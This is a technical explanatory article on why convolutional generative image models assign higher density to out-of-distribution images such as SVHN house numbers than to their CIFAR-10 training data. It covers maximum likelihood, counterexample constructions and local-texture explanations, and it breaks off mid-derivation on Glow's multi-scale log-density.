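# Inductive biases in image generative models and why convolutional structure can hurt out-of-distribution detection

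## What does an image model's density measure, and which images receive the most of it?

A generative model of images is a neural network trained on a collection of pictures to represent the probability distribution behind them. Many such models can both produce new images and assign any given image a density, a number that measures how concentrated the model's probability is around that image. Density could serve as a safety check for classifiers. A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will return an answer for a chest X-ray too, often with high confidence. A density model trained on the same photographs should give the X-ray a low density, which would flag it as unlike the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of separating images that come from the distribution behind the training data (in-distribution) from images that come from a different one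 (out-of-distribution).

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on photographs of everyday objects assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. This was an early problem for the plan to detect unfamiliar images by their low density. One of several competing explanations is that convolution, the operation at the core of most image networks, favours regularities among neighbouring pixels that nearly all images share.

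### Density, probability and bits

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A density is a non-negative function $p(x)$ on that space that integrates to one. Much of the literature calls the value $p(x)$ the likelihood of the image $x$.

A density is not a probability. To get a probability from it one has to pick a region $\Omega$ of the space and integrate:

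$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$$

The density at a point depends on the units of the pixel values. Rescaling them from a range of 0 to 256 to a range of 0 to 1 multiplies every image's density by 256 once for each of its 3,072 values, but changes no probabilities. Densities are therefore meaningful only when compared on the same scale. A region with very high density can also have almost no probability if it is very small.

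Training usually follows the principle of maximum likelihood: adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ until the average log density of the training images is as high as possible. The justification runs through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model $p_\theta$ lies from the true distribution $p^*$. With $N$ training images,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \int p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n) \;-\; H[p^*]$$

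The last term, the entropy of the true distribution, does not depend on $\theta$, so raising the average log density of the data is equivalent to reducing the divergence.

Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a model with a continuous density could raise its score without limit by placing ever taller spikes on those numbers. The standard remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The noisy versions of an image fill a unit cube, and integrating the model's density over that cube gives the model's probability for that image. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the average log density of the noisy data can never exceed the average log of these probabilities, so raising the first raises a lower bound on the second.

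This link to probability gives density a concrete unit. An ideal compression program built on a model needs $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits to store the image $x$, where $P(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. Dividing the negative base-2 log density by the number of pixel values $D$ gives bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

A lower score, measured in bits per dimension, means higher density. A model that treats all 256 possible values as equally likely scores 8.00, the number of bits an uncompressed file uses to store each value. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. On this set, a multivariate Gaussian scores 4.70, and the neural networks of 2016 to 2018 score between 3.0 and 3.5.

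Bits per dimension is a poor guide to whether a model produces convincing pictures. Theis and colleagues show this with a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. The log density of any image is at most $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, lower under the mixture than under the good model. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, too small a difference to notice in a table of results, even though almost all of the mixture's samples are noise.

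The support of a distribution is the set of images it can produce, and the true density is zero outside it. Common models never reproduce those zeros exactly. A Gaussian's density is positive everywhere, and the softmax function, which many networks use to output probabilities, never returns exactly zero. Every image therefore receives some density, and out-of-distribution detection depends on how much. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the usual method to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The method fits a density to the inputs on which a classifier was trained, and the classifier rejects any input whose density falls below a chosen threshold. Total probability is fixed at one, so a model that assigns more of it to the region around the training images must assign less elsewhere, and the hope is that images unlike them will receive less.

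Any threshold trades false alarms against misses. To avoid picking one, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a random in-distribution image scores above a random out-of-distribution image. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, out-of-distribution images tend to score higher than in-distribution ones.

### Four kinds of model

An autoregressive model predicts an image one value at a time. The chain rule of probability allows any joint distribution to be written as a product,

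$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

so a network that outputs a distribution for each value, given the earlier ones, thereby defines a probability for the whole image. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced PixelCNN, which works through the image row by row. At each pixel it predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both, each time over 256 discrete values. The layers are convolutions, with a mask that sets to zero every weight on a pixel still to come. PixelCNN can score all the positions of a finished image in parallel. Generating one is slow, because each new value has to go back in as input. PixelCNN scores 3.14 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

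A normalizing flow takes a different route to an exact density. It is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ of the same length, trained so that the images of the training set come out looking like draws from a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

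The determinant corrects for the way $f$ stretches or squeezes space near $x$, and the relative weight of the two terms matters a good deal to the puzzle. For a general function on 3,072 dimensions the determinant would be hopelessly expensive. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, kept it cheap with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input in two, copies the first part unchanged, and shifts and scales the second part by amounts computed from the first:

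$$y_{1:d} = x_{1:d}, \qquad y_{d+1:D} = x_{d+1:D}\odot \exp\big(s(x_{1:d})\big) + t(x_{1:d})$$

The matrix of derivatives is triangular, so the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of $s$. Undoing the layer never requires inverting $s$ or $t$, so they can be arbitrarily complex, and Dinh and colleagues used deep convolutional networks for them. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) added a learned mixing of the channels between coupling layers and lowered the CIFAR-10 score from RealNVP's 3.49 to 3.35. Glow became the standard test model for work on density and unfamiliar images.

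A variational autoencoder, or VAE, explains each image by a latent variable $z$, a hidden list of numbers with a simple prior distribution $p(z)$. A decoder network turns $z$ into a distribution over images. The density of an image is then an average over every $z$ that might have produced it, an integral that nobody can compute for a realistic decoder. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained a second network, the encoder, to guess which values of $z$ could have given rise to the image, and used the guess $q(z \mid x)$ to compute a lower bound:

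$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes each bit of information about the image that $z$ carries beyond the prior. A VAE's reported density is therefore usually an estimate or a bound, whereas a flow's is exact.

A diffusion model adds noise to an image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. The model can be read as a VAE whose many layers of latent variables are the noisy images, so it also gives a lower bound on the log density. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) splits the code length of its CIFAR-10 model with the best-looking samples into two parts. Encoding the image to within an average error of 0.95 on the 0-to-255 scale takes 1.78 bits per dimension. The remaining 1.97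 bits per dimension, more than half of the total, encode corrections too small to see. A related design, the continuous normalizing flow, replaces the random steps with a smooth deterministic path and gives an exact density through a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula. Models of the diffusion family have since overtaken Glow by a wide margin. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) compresses CIFAR-10 to 2.37 bits per dimension.

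### Convolution and its two assumptions

All four kinds of model need a network that takes an image-shaped array and returns another array, and for most of their history that network has been convolutional. The simplest alternative is a dense layer, in which every output value depends on every input value through a separate weight. A dense layer that maps one 32 by 32 colour image to another needs 3,072 × 3,072 weights, about 9.4 million, while a convolution with a 3 by 3 window between images of the same shape needs 81.

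The saving comes from two assumptions, which Weiler identifies in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* as the two differences between convolutional networks and plain dense ones. The first is that connections are local, so each output pixel depends only on the 3 by 3 patch of input around it. That patch holds 27 values, so the pixel's three colour channels need 27 × 3 = 81 weights. With a separate set of weights at each of the 1,024 positions, the layer would still need about 83,000. The second assumption is that every position uses the same 81 weights. This sharing makes the layer translation equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts by two pixels, so does the output, apart from effects at the border.

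Stacking layers weakens the assumption of locality. Each further 3 by 3 convolution adds two pixels to the width of the patch that can influence an output, so fifteen of them cover a window 31 pixels across, nearly the full width of a CIFAR-10 image. Thickstun, in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, says that depth mitigates the locality bias. A deep convolutional network can combine distant parts of an image, but only through a long chain of local steps, while relations between neighbours are available from the first layer.

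A dense layer can do everything a convolution can, but only if most of its 9.4 million weights are zero and the rest repeat the same 81 numbers in the right pattern. A finite training set doesn't force that arrangement, and a great many other settings of the weights would fit the same images equally well. An inductive bias is anything in the architecture or the training that favours one solution among those that fit the data equally well. Convolution has a strong one, which becomes clear if we apply the same random rearrangement of the 1,024 pixel positions to every image in the dataset. The task is exactly as hard as before for a dense network, because its layers don't encode which pixels are neighbours. But it becomes much harder for a convolutional network, because a pixel's neighbours no longer carry any special information about it.

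Convolution works so well on natural images because neighbouring pixels carry information about each other. According to the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, all learning depends on inductive bias, which helps a model generalize from few examples if it matches reality and does harm if it doesn't. Density models complicate this, because a bias that matches the training images perfectly can match images from other sources just as well.

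### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, then measured the density it gave to images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from Google Street View in the same 32 by 32 colour format. Their model was somewhat smaller than the original Glow so that it would fit on one graphics processor. They repeated the experiment with 28 by 28 grey images, training on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and testing on MNIST (handwritten digits). They also scored images of a single constant value and images of random noise. The last column of the table gives each average multiplied by the number of pixel values.

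| Training set | Images scored | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 | 10,402 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| CIFAR-10 | constant grey | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 15.773 | 48,455 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 | 2,319 |
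| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| Fashion-MNIST | constant black | 0.339 | 266 |
| Fashion-MNIST | random noise | 8.686 | 6,810 |

SVHN images average 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 test images. Over the 3,072 dimensions of one image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density ratio with nearly a thousand digits. A compressor built on this model would store the average CIFAR-10 photograph in about 1,330 bytes and the average SVHN house number in about 920, although the model's training set contained no house numbers. Overfitting cannot explain the difference, since the gap between training and test photographs is only 0.078 bits per dimension. A few outliers do not explain it either, because the whole SVHN distribution lies on the high-density side in the histograms that Nalisnick and colleagues plot.

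A Glow model trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model scores only 0.332 higher on the same images, less than a third of the gap between the two datasets. The CIFAR-10 model therefore gives house numbers less density than a model trained on them does, but the effect of unfamiliarity is small compared with the advantage that house numbers have for some other reason.

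The results for constant images suggest what that other reason might be. A flat grey square, which resembles nothing in CIFAR-10, scored 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher density than any of the datasets that Nalisnick and colleagues scored with this model. Random noise scored 15.773 bits, nearly double the 8.00 that a model with no knowledge of images would need, so a density threshold would reject it. The threshold therefore rejects complicated images from outside the training distribution but accepts plain ones.

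Other datasets gave similar results. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gives higher density to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, gives much higher density to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher density to CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The effect does not occur in reverse. Glow models trained on SVHN give lower density to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, as hoped, and models trained on MNIST give lower density to Fashion-MNIST than to MNIST.

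*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) measures this asymmetry by AUROC, using a continuous normalizing flow instead of Glow. When the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the log density reaches an AUROC of 10.5%, meaning that a random CIFAR-10 image has a higher density than a random SVHN image about one time in ten. When the datasets are swapped, the AUROC is 98.0%. A model trained on CelebA scores 17.9% against SVHN and 72.8% against CIFAR-10. Flagging images with high density instead of low density would work for the CIFAR-10 model against SVHN but fail for the SVHN model against CIFAR-10, and whoever deploys a detector does not know in advance which kind of foreign image will arrive. For a CIFAR-10 model against CelebA, the AUROC is 49.6%, which is so close to chance that neither rule would help.

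Nalisnick and colleagues also checked whether the problem was specific to flows. RealNVP behaved like Glow, as did a PixelCNN and a convolutional VAE on both CIFAR-10 against SVHN and Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. These models compute density differently, the PixelCNN as a product of predictions and the VAE through a latent variable, so the change-of-variables formula and the VAE's approximations are unlikely to explain the shared result. Stopping training early does not help either, because at no point in Glow's training on CIFAR-10 do the photographs receive higher density than the house numbers.

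Independently trained models apparently agree in giving images of house numbers (SVHN) high density, so the cause is systematic rather than an accident of one training run. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged their densities, and the histograms hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average of five densities is always at least a fifth of the largest. If one model gives an SVHN image high density, the average can be at most 2.3 bits lower, while the gap between the datasets is 3,300 bits. Bomatter and colleagues gave disagreement more weight by subtracting the variance of five flows' log densities from their mean. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 10.5% to 33.2%, but SVHN images still usually scored higher than the familiar CIFAR-10 images, and the variance itself overlapped heavily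 between the two datasets.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reproduces the effect in Glow. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) finds it outside vision too, reporting that artificially smoothed recordings of brain activity receive higher density than genuine ones.

Nalisnick and colleagues offered the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values as a partial explanation. They also wrote that the models seem to capture "low-level statistics rather than high-level semantics", and named better inductive biases as one possible remedy. Their experiments could not test that suggestion. Glow, RealNVP, PixelCNN and the VAE are all built from convolutions and all trained by maximum likelihood or a bound on it, but share little else, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of convolution from the effect of the training objective.

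## Why does maximum likelihood training leave the density of unrelated images undecided?

Of the two suspects, convolution and the training objective, the objective is easier to analyse, because it is a single formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n)$$

The maximum likelihood objective includes the model's density only at the training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Total probability is one, so raising the density around these images takes probability away from elsewhere, but the objective doesn't determine which other images lose it.

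A model maximizes $\mathcal{L}$ by putting a spike on each training image and zero density everywhere else. It would be useless as a detector because it would reject every new photograph of a dog or a truck. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that real flows stay far from this optimum, since they give training and test photographs similar densities. Anywhere below the optimum, infinitely many distributions reach the same value of the objective, and they can assign completely different densities to images of house numbers.

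### Moving probability without changing the score

Kirichenko and colleagues prove this with a short construction. They start with any density $p$ that never exceeds some bound $u$, a training set, a finite list of outside images, and an arbitrarily large number $c$. They then build a second density $p'$ that equals $p$ at every training image and is at least $c$ at every outside image.

The first step is to draw a ball of radius $r$ around each training image. The probability inside these balls is at most $u$ times their total volume, so it shrinks to zero as $r$ does. At some radius the balls hold a probability $m$ of no more than one half, and the construction fixes $r$ there. The second step is to draw small balls around the outside images, with a total volume of $1/(2c)$. The new density is then

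$$p'(x) = \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{in the balls around training images}\\ 2c\,(1-m) & \text{in the balls around outside images}\\ 0 & \text{everywhere else}\end{cases}$$

The outside balls hold $2c(1-m)\cdot\frac{1}{2c} = 1-m$ of the probability and the training balls hold $m$, so the total is one. Since $m$ is at most one half, the density at the outside images is at least $c$. The density at the training images is exactly what it was before, and so is $\mathcal{L}$. (The two sets of balls must not overlap, but smaller balls solve that unless an outside image is identical to a training image.)

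Actual training adds noise to the pixel values, so it uses points from all over the unit cube around each image. Keeping the density fixed on these whole cubes preserves the training score, while keeping it fixed only in tiny balls around the images would not. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues needs 10,402 bits for an average CIFAR-10 training image, which corresponds to a probability of roughly $2^{-10{,}402}$. The cubes around all 50,000 training images therefore hold roughly $2^{-10{,}386}$ of the total. Almost all of the model's probability lies elsewhere and could be redistributed there without changing the training score. A test set doesn't prevent this either, because the density can also be kept fixed on the cubes around another 10,000 images, which hold similarly little probability.

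Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models of the CelebA faces. One spreads its probability evenly over all images of faces, including slightly noisy or brightened ones. The other spreads it evenly over a region of the same volume that contains every smooth, structured image, including images of house numbers, but no noisy faces. Both give the training faces the same density, so they have the same training likelihood. A person would choose the first model, but Kirichenko and colleagues argue that flows learn something like the second.

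Something other than the objective must therefore determine which solution training finds, and the candidates are the architecture, the initial weights and the way the optimizer searches. The proof doesn't show that convolution is responsible, because it doesn't involve a network and applies equally to a dense network or a plain Gaussian. The same construction could set the density of every house-number image to zero, so it can't explain why independently trained models all err in the same direction. The proof also shows only that $p'$ exists, not that a given network can represent anything like it, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that RealNVP could separate pairs of datasets when trained explicitly to lower the density of one.

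Some direct evidence also counts against assuming that convolution is responsible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tests the Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model that removes noise with a transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. The model was trained on ImageNet, and images were scored by its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on log density. It failed badly at detecting close-up photographs of textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

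### Good samples, wrong ranking

The construction depends on the training set being finite. With unlimited data, training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself, which has a single minimum at the true distribution, so more data should remove the freedom to choose the density of unrelated images. However, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) shows that a model can come extremely close to this minimum and still assign higher density to unrelated images than to images from the true distribution.

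Their example uses plain probabilities instead of densities. Suppose the true distribution consists of one million images, each with probability $10^{-6}$, and that 10,000 other images lie outside it. A model that spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the real images and 1% evenly over the outside ones gives each real image a probability of $0.99\times10^{-6}$ and each outside image $0.01/10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$. Every outside image then ranks above every real one, even though the model still generates a real image 99 times out of 100.

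The average log probability of the real images falls from −13.8155 to −13.8255 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Zhang and colleagues label these values negative log-likelihoods, which is a sign slip. They also repeat the calculation with smaller outside sets:

| Outside images | Probability moved | Each outside image | Each real image | Average log probability of real images (nats) |
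|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 0 | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9900 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9990 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.8156 |

In general, the outside images rank above the others once the total probability misplaced on them exceeds their share of all the images counted, so a smaller error is enough when there are fewer outside images.

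Measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation for real data. Their Glow model trained on SVHN uses 6,319 bits to encode an average house-number image, which suggests that no more than about $2^{6{,}319}$ distinct images make up the bulk of that distribution. The CIFAR-10 model gives each of them a probability of about $2^{-7{,}339}$. Multiplying the two gives the total probability that the CIFAR-10 model places on house numbers, roughly $2^{-1{,}020}$, or about $10^{-307}$. The model would almost never generate one, even though it gives each one far more density than it gives a typical photograph. Removing all of that probability would improve the training score by about $10^{-307}$ bits, which is too little to affect training. The estimate treats every house number as average, but it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion.

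*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes the situation in the same terms. Probability is density times volume, and the puzzling images have high density but occupy so little volume that they don't appear among a model's samples.

### Why smooth images occupy little volume

All of this depends on simple images being rare among possible images. Zhang and colleagues concede that the volumes of real image distributions are hard to determine, but give a good reason to expect large differences. There are only $256^3$ images of one solid colour, about 17 million, because the first pixel determines all the others. In random noise no pixel determines any other, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible noise images.

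Real datasets lie between these extremes, and small differences per pixel compound over a whole image. Suppose each value in a smooth image lies within 2 steps of its neighbour's value, which leaves 5 choices. In a textured image it can lie within 20 steps, which leaves 41 choices, or 8.2 times as many. Over 3,072 values, this makes textured images more numerous by a factor with about 2,800 digits. Images of house numbers, with their flat backgrounds, are plausibly closer to the smooth end than CIFAR-10 photographs.

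Counting also explains why the effect runs in one direction. A model trained on house numbers has to spread its probability over the house numbers. If photographs are far more numerous, the model cannot give all of them higher density than the house numbers get, because the total would exceed one. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* draws a similar conclusion from intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an image can change while remaining the same kind of image. Sets of lower intrinsic dimension fill less volume, and outside images get higher density than the training images only when the outside images are simpler. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated intrinsic dimension for MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other datasets, and found that it was far smaller than the number of pixels in every case.

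An experiment with noise fits this account. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then added Gaussian noise to the SVHN test images, which spreads them over a larger volume. As the standard deviation of the noise increased from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 100%, with most of the rise by about 0.01. I don't think this supports volume over convolution as the explanation, though, because noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so an explanation based on local features predicts the same result.

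### What misplaced probability costs

Maximum likelihood training minimizes a divergence that averages $\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$ over images drawn from the true distribution $p^*$. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) points out that this divergence grows without limit as the model's density approaches zero where real images exist, but that the model's density adds nothing where no real images exist, because the weight $p^*(x)$ is zero there.

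Density outside the support still has an indirect cost, because it uses up probability that the real images could have had. Suppose a model matches the true distribution perfectly except that it diverts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its probability to images outside the support. Every real image then has $(1-\varepsilon)$ times its true density, and the divergence is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = -\log_2(1-\varepsilon)\ \text{bits}$$

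Diverting 1% of a model's probability from photographs to unrelated images raises the average loss by 0.0145 bits per image, and diverting half raises it by one bit. The loss rises far more when the model gives some photographs much too little density. If 1% of the photographs get a density $2^{1000}$ times too low, the average loss rises by about 10 bits, and if they get zero density, the loss is infinite.

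The divergence depends only on the amount $\varepsilon$, so it is the same whether the model spreads this probability thinly over random noise or concentrates it on a small set of house numbers. A detector's performance, however, depends heavily on where the probability goes. Even with unlimited data, training would therefore provide only a weak incentive to reduce $\varepsilon$, and none to put the remaining probability where it wouldn't harm detection.

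When a model is too simple for its data, the asymmetry tends to make it spread out. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. Maximum likelihood produced a broad Gaussian that covered all the data and much empty space, while two other training criteria produced a narrow one that covered only one cluster. For example, if one-dimensional data form two equal, tight clusters around −5 and 5, the maximum likelihood Gaussian is centred on 0, so its density is highest where there are no data.

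Reversing the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$ would penalize the model for placing probability where real images are rare. But *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that computing this divergence requires the true density at images the model generates. Nobody has that density for photographs. Training with the usual direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$, needs only samples from $p^*$. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a classifier that learns to distinguish its output from real images, approximate a symmetric compromise between the two directions, but they don't provide a tractable density to use as a score.

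Fitting the data better with the same objective does not reliably improve out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares RealNVP models of different sizes, all trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The worst-fitting models were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the models assigned higher density to held-out faces.

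### Why a flow never reaches zero

A standard flow cannot give unrelated images zero density, whatever its training objective. It maps every possible image to a latent point where the Gaussian density is positive, and the map's Jacobian determinant is never zero because the map is smooth in both directions.

A positive density could still be negligibly small, but flows also have trouble making it that small. The true support may have a different shape from the Gaussian's, for instance because it comes in separate pieces or has holes. A continuous invertible map can bend and stretch space but cannot tear it, so it cannot turn one shape into the other. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a flow can approximate the target arbitrarily well only if the factor by which it stretches or squeezes some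 distances grows without bound. In the paper's two-dimensional experiments, a ten-layer flow with a cap on stretching put visible probability in the gaps between the data, and a hundred-layer one put less there. RealNVP and Glow have no such cap, so the theorem does not rule out a close approximation.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) note in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that if house numbers lay entirely outside the support of the photographs, a perfect model would give them an average log density of minus infinity. The measured values are finite, so on that assumption imperfect fit must be part of the problem. Density leaking outside the support explains why house numbers have nonzero density, but not why their density is higher than that of photographs. PixelCNN, which has no invertible map, also gives house numbers the higher density.

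### What a detector needs

Out-of-distribution detection requires two things of a density model. Write $S$ for the support of the true distribution and $\tau$ for a density that nearly all real images exceed. The model should keep its probability on the support and push its density down outside it:

$$\int_S p_\theta(x)\,dx \approx 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_\theta(x) < \tau \ \text{ for } x \notin S$$

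The first condition does not imply the second. In the example of Zhang and colleagues, 99% of the probability is on the support, yet every outside image has a higher density than every real one. The second condition requires only that outside images have a lower density than real ones, not zero density. A model with a continuous density can meet it only for images some distance from the support, because the density cannot drop abruptly at the edge. Applying the second condition to images of house numbers also assumes that they lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, which some researchers dispute.

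Nobody can check either condition directly, because the support is known only through samples. A useful model has to give high density to unseen photographs and low density to unseen images of house numbers. Neither kind of image appears in the training objective, so the difference in their densities has to come from how the model generalizes.

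## Why do convolutional models judge images by local texture?

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that local features, such as smoothness between neighbouring pixels, are common to natural images and account for most of the density that a deep generative model assigns to an image. They also proposed that convolution increases the share these features contribute. If they are right, a convolutional model should assign high density to a smooth dataset like SVHN, whatever its training set.

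The hypothesis offers a common explanation for several earlier findings. Researchers had noticed that they could predict the density a model assigns to an image quite well from features that depend little on what the image depicts: the size of its PNG file, the number of zero-valued pixels in a picture of clothing or a digit, or the size and smoothness of its background.

### Ranking images by density

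Most of the tests use Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two models rank the same images by density. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The simplest test scores images without any neural network. Schirrmeister and colleagues took each pixel value and subtracted the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. In a smooth image, most of these differences are close to zero. The distributions of the differences overlap heavily for CIFAR-10, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large and varied collection of small pictures. All three distributions are centred on zero, and SVHN's has the tallest peak there because its images are the smoothest. The researchers then used a 100-bin histogram to estimate the density of each difference, and summed the log densities over an image to get its score.

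This score is not a true density, because each pixel value also contributes to its neighbours' averages. It still ranks CIFAR-10 and SVHN images much as Glow does, with a correlation above 0.83 whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or Tiny Images.

Restricting Glow itself to small patches reproduces the full model's rankings even more closely. Schirrmeister and colleagues cut each 32 by 32 image into sixteen patches of 8 by 8 pixels and trained a small Glow on the patches. The image's log density is the sum of the patches' log densities, which treats the patches as independent. Shuffling them would therefore leave the score unchanged, although it would make a dog or a truck unrecognizable. The patch model's densities correlate at more than 0.95 with those of full Glow models. When both models are trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation rounds to 1.0.

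Schirrmeister and colleagues ran another experiment that changed the images instead of the model. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a human viewer, the result resembles the image that supplied the phases. But its density under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 correlates at more than 0.8 with the density of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and at less than 0.05 with the density of the image that supplied the phases. Recognizable content can therefore change almost completely with little effect on density. The experiment is weaker evidence that density depends on nearby pixels in particular, because amplitudes reflect correlations between distant pixels as well as nearby ones.

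The training set has little effect on how Glow models rank images by likelihood. For models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, the densities of every pair correlate at more than 0.96. The figure for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST is 0.85. Schirrmeister and colleagues also found that a Glow trained on Tiny Images scores 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, while one trained on CIFAR-10 scores 3.40. Those two datasets are similar, so SVHN is a harder test. On SVHN, the Tiny Images model scores 2.34 and the SVHN model 2.07, a difference of about 830 bits per image.

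A difference of this kind does not lower a rank correlation if it affects all images about equally. High correlations therefore show only that the models rank images in nearly the same order, not that the models are the same.

This shared order explains why out-of-distribution detection works in one direction and fails in the other. In the experiments of Schirrmeister and colleagues, a Glow trained on SVHN reaches an AUROC of 98.3% against CIFAR-10, which means it ranks a random house number above a random photograph 98.3% of the time. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 reaches only 8.8% against SVHN because it also ranks the house number higher 91.2% of the time. Training on photographs instead of house numbers lowers this rate by only seven percentage points, so the two models rank the images in much the same way. The continuous flow of Bomatter and colleagues fits the same pattern.

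### Where in Glow the density comes from

Glow processes an image at three scales, which makes it possible to divide the log density into parts. The first scale rearranges the image into a 16 by 16 grid with 12 values at each position and transforms it with coupling layers. Half of the resulting 3,072 values become the final latent values $z_1$. The other half, $h_1$, go to the second scale, which works on an 8 by 8 grid and outputs half of its values as $z_2$. The third scale transforms the rest on a 4 by 4 grid to produce $z_3$. The three outputs hold 1,536, 768 and 768 values, respectively.

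With $h_0 = x$ for the image and $y_i$ for everything that scale $i$ outputs, the change-of-variables formula splits into one contribution per scale:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \log p_Z(z_i) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|$$

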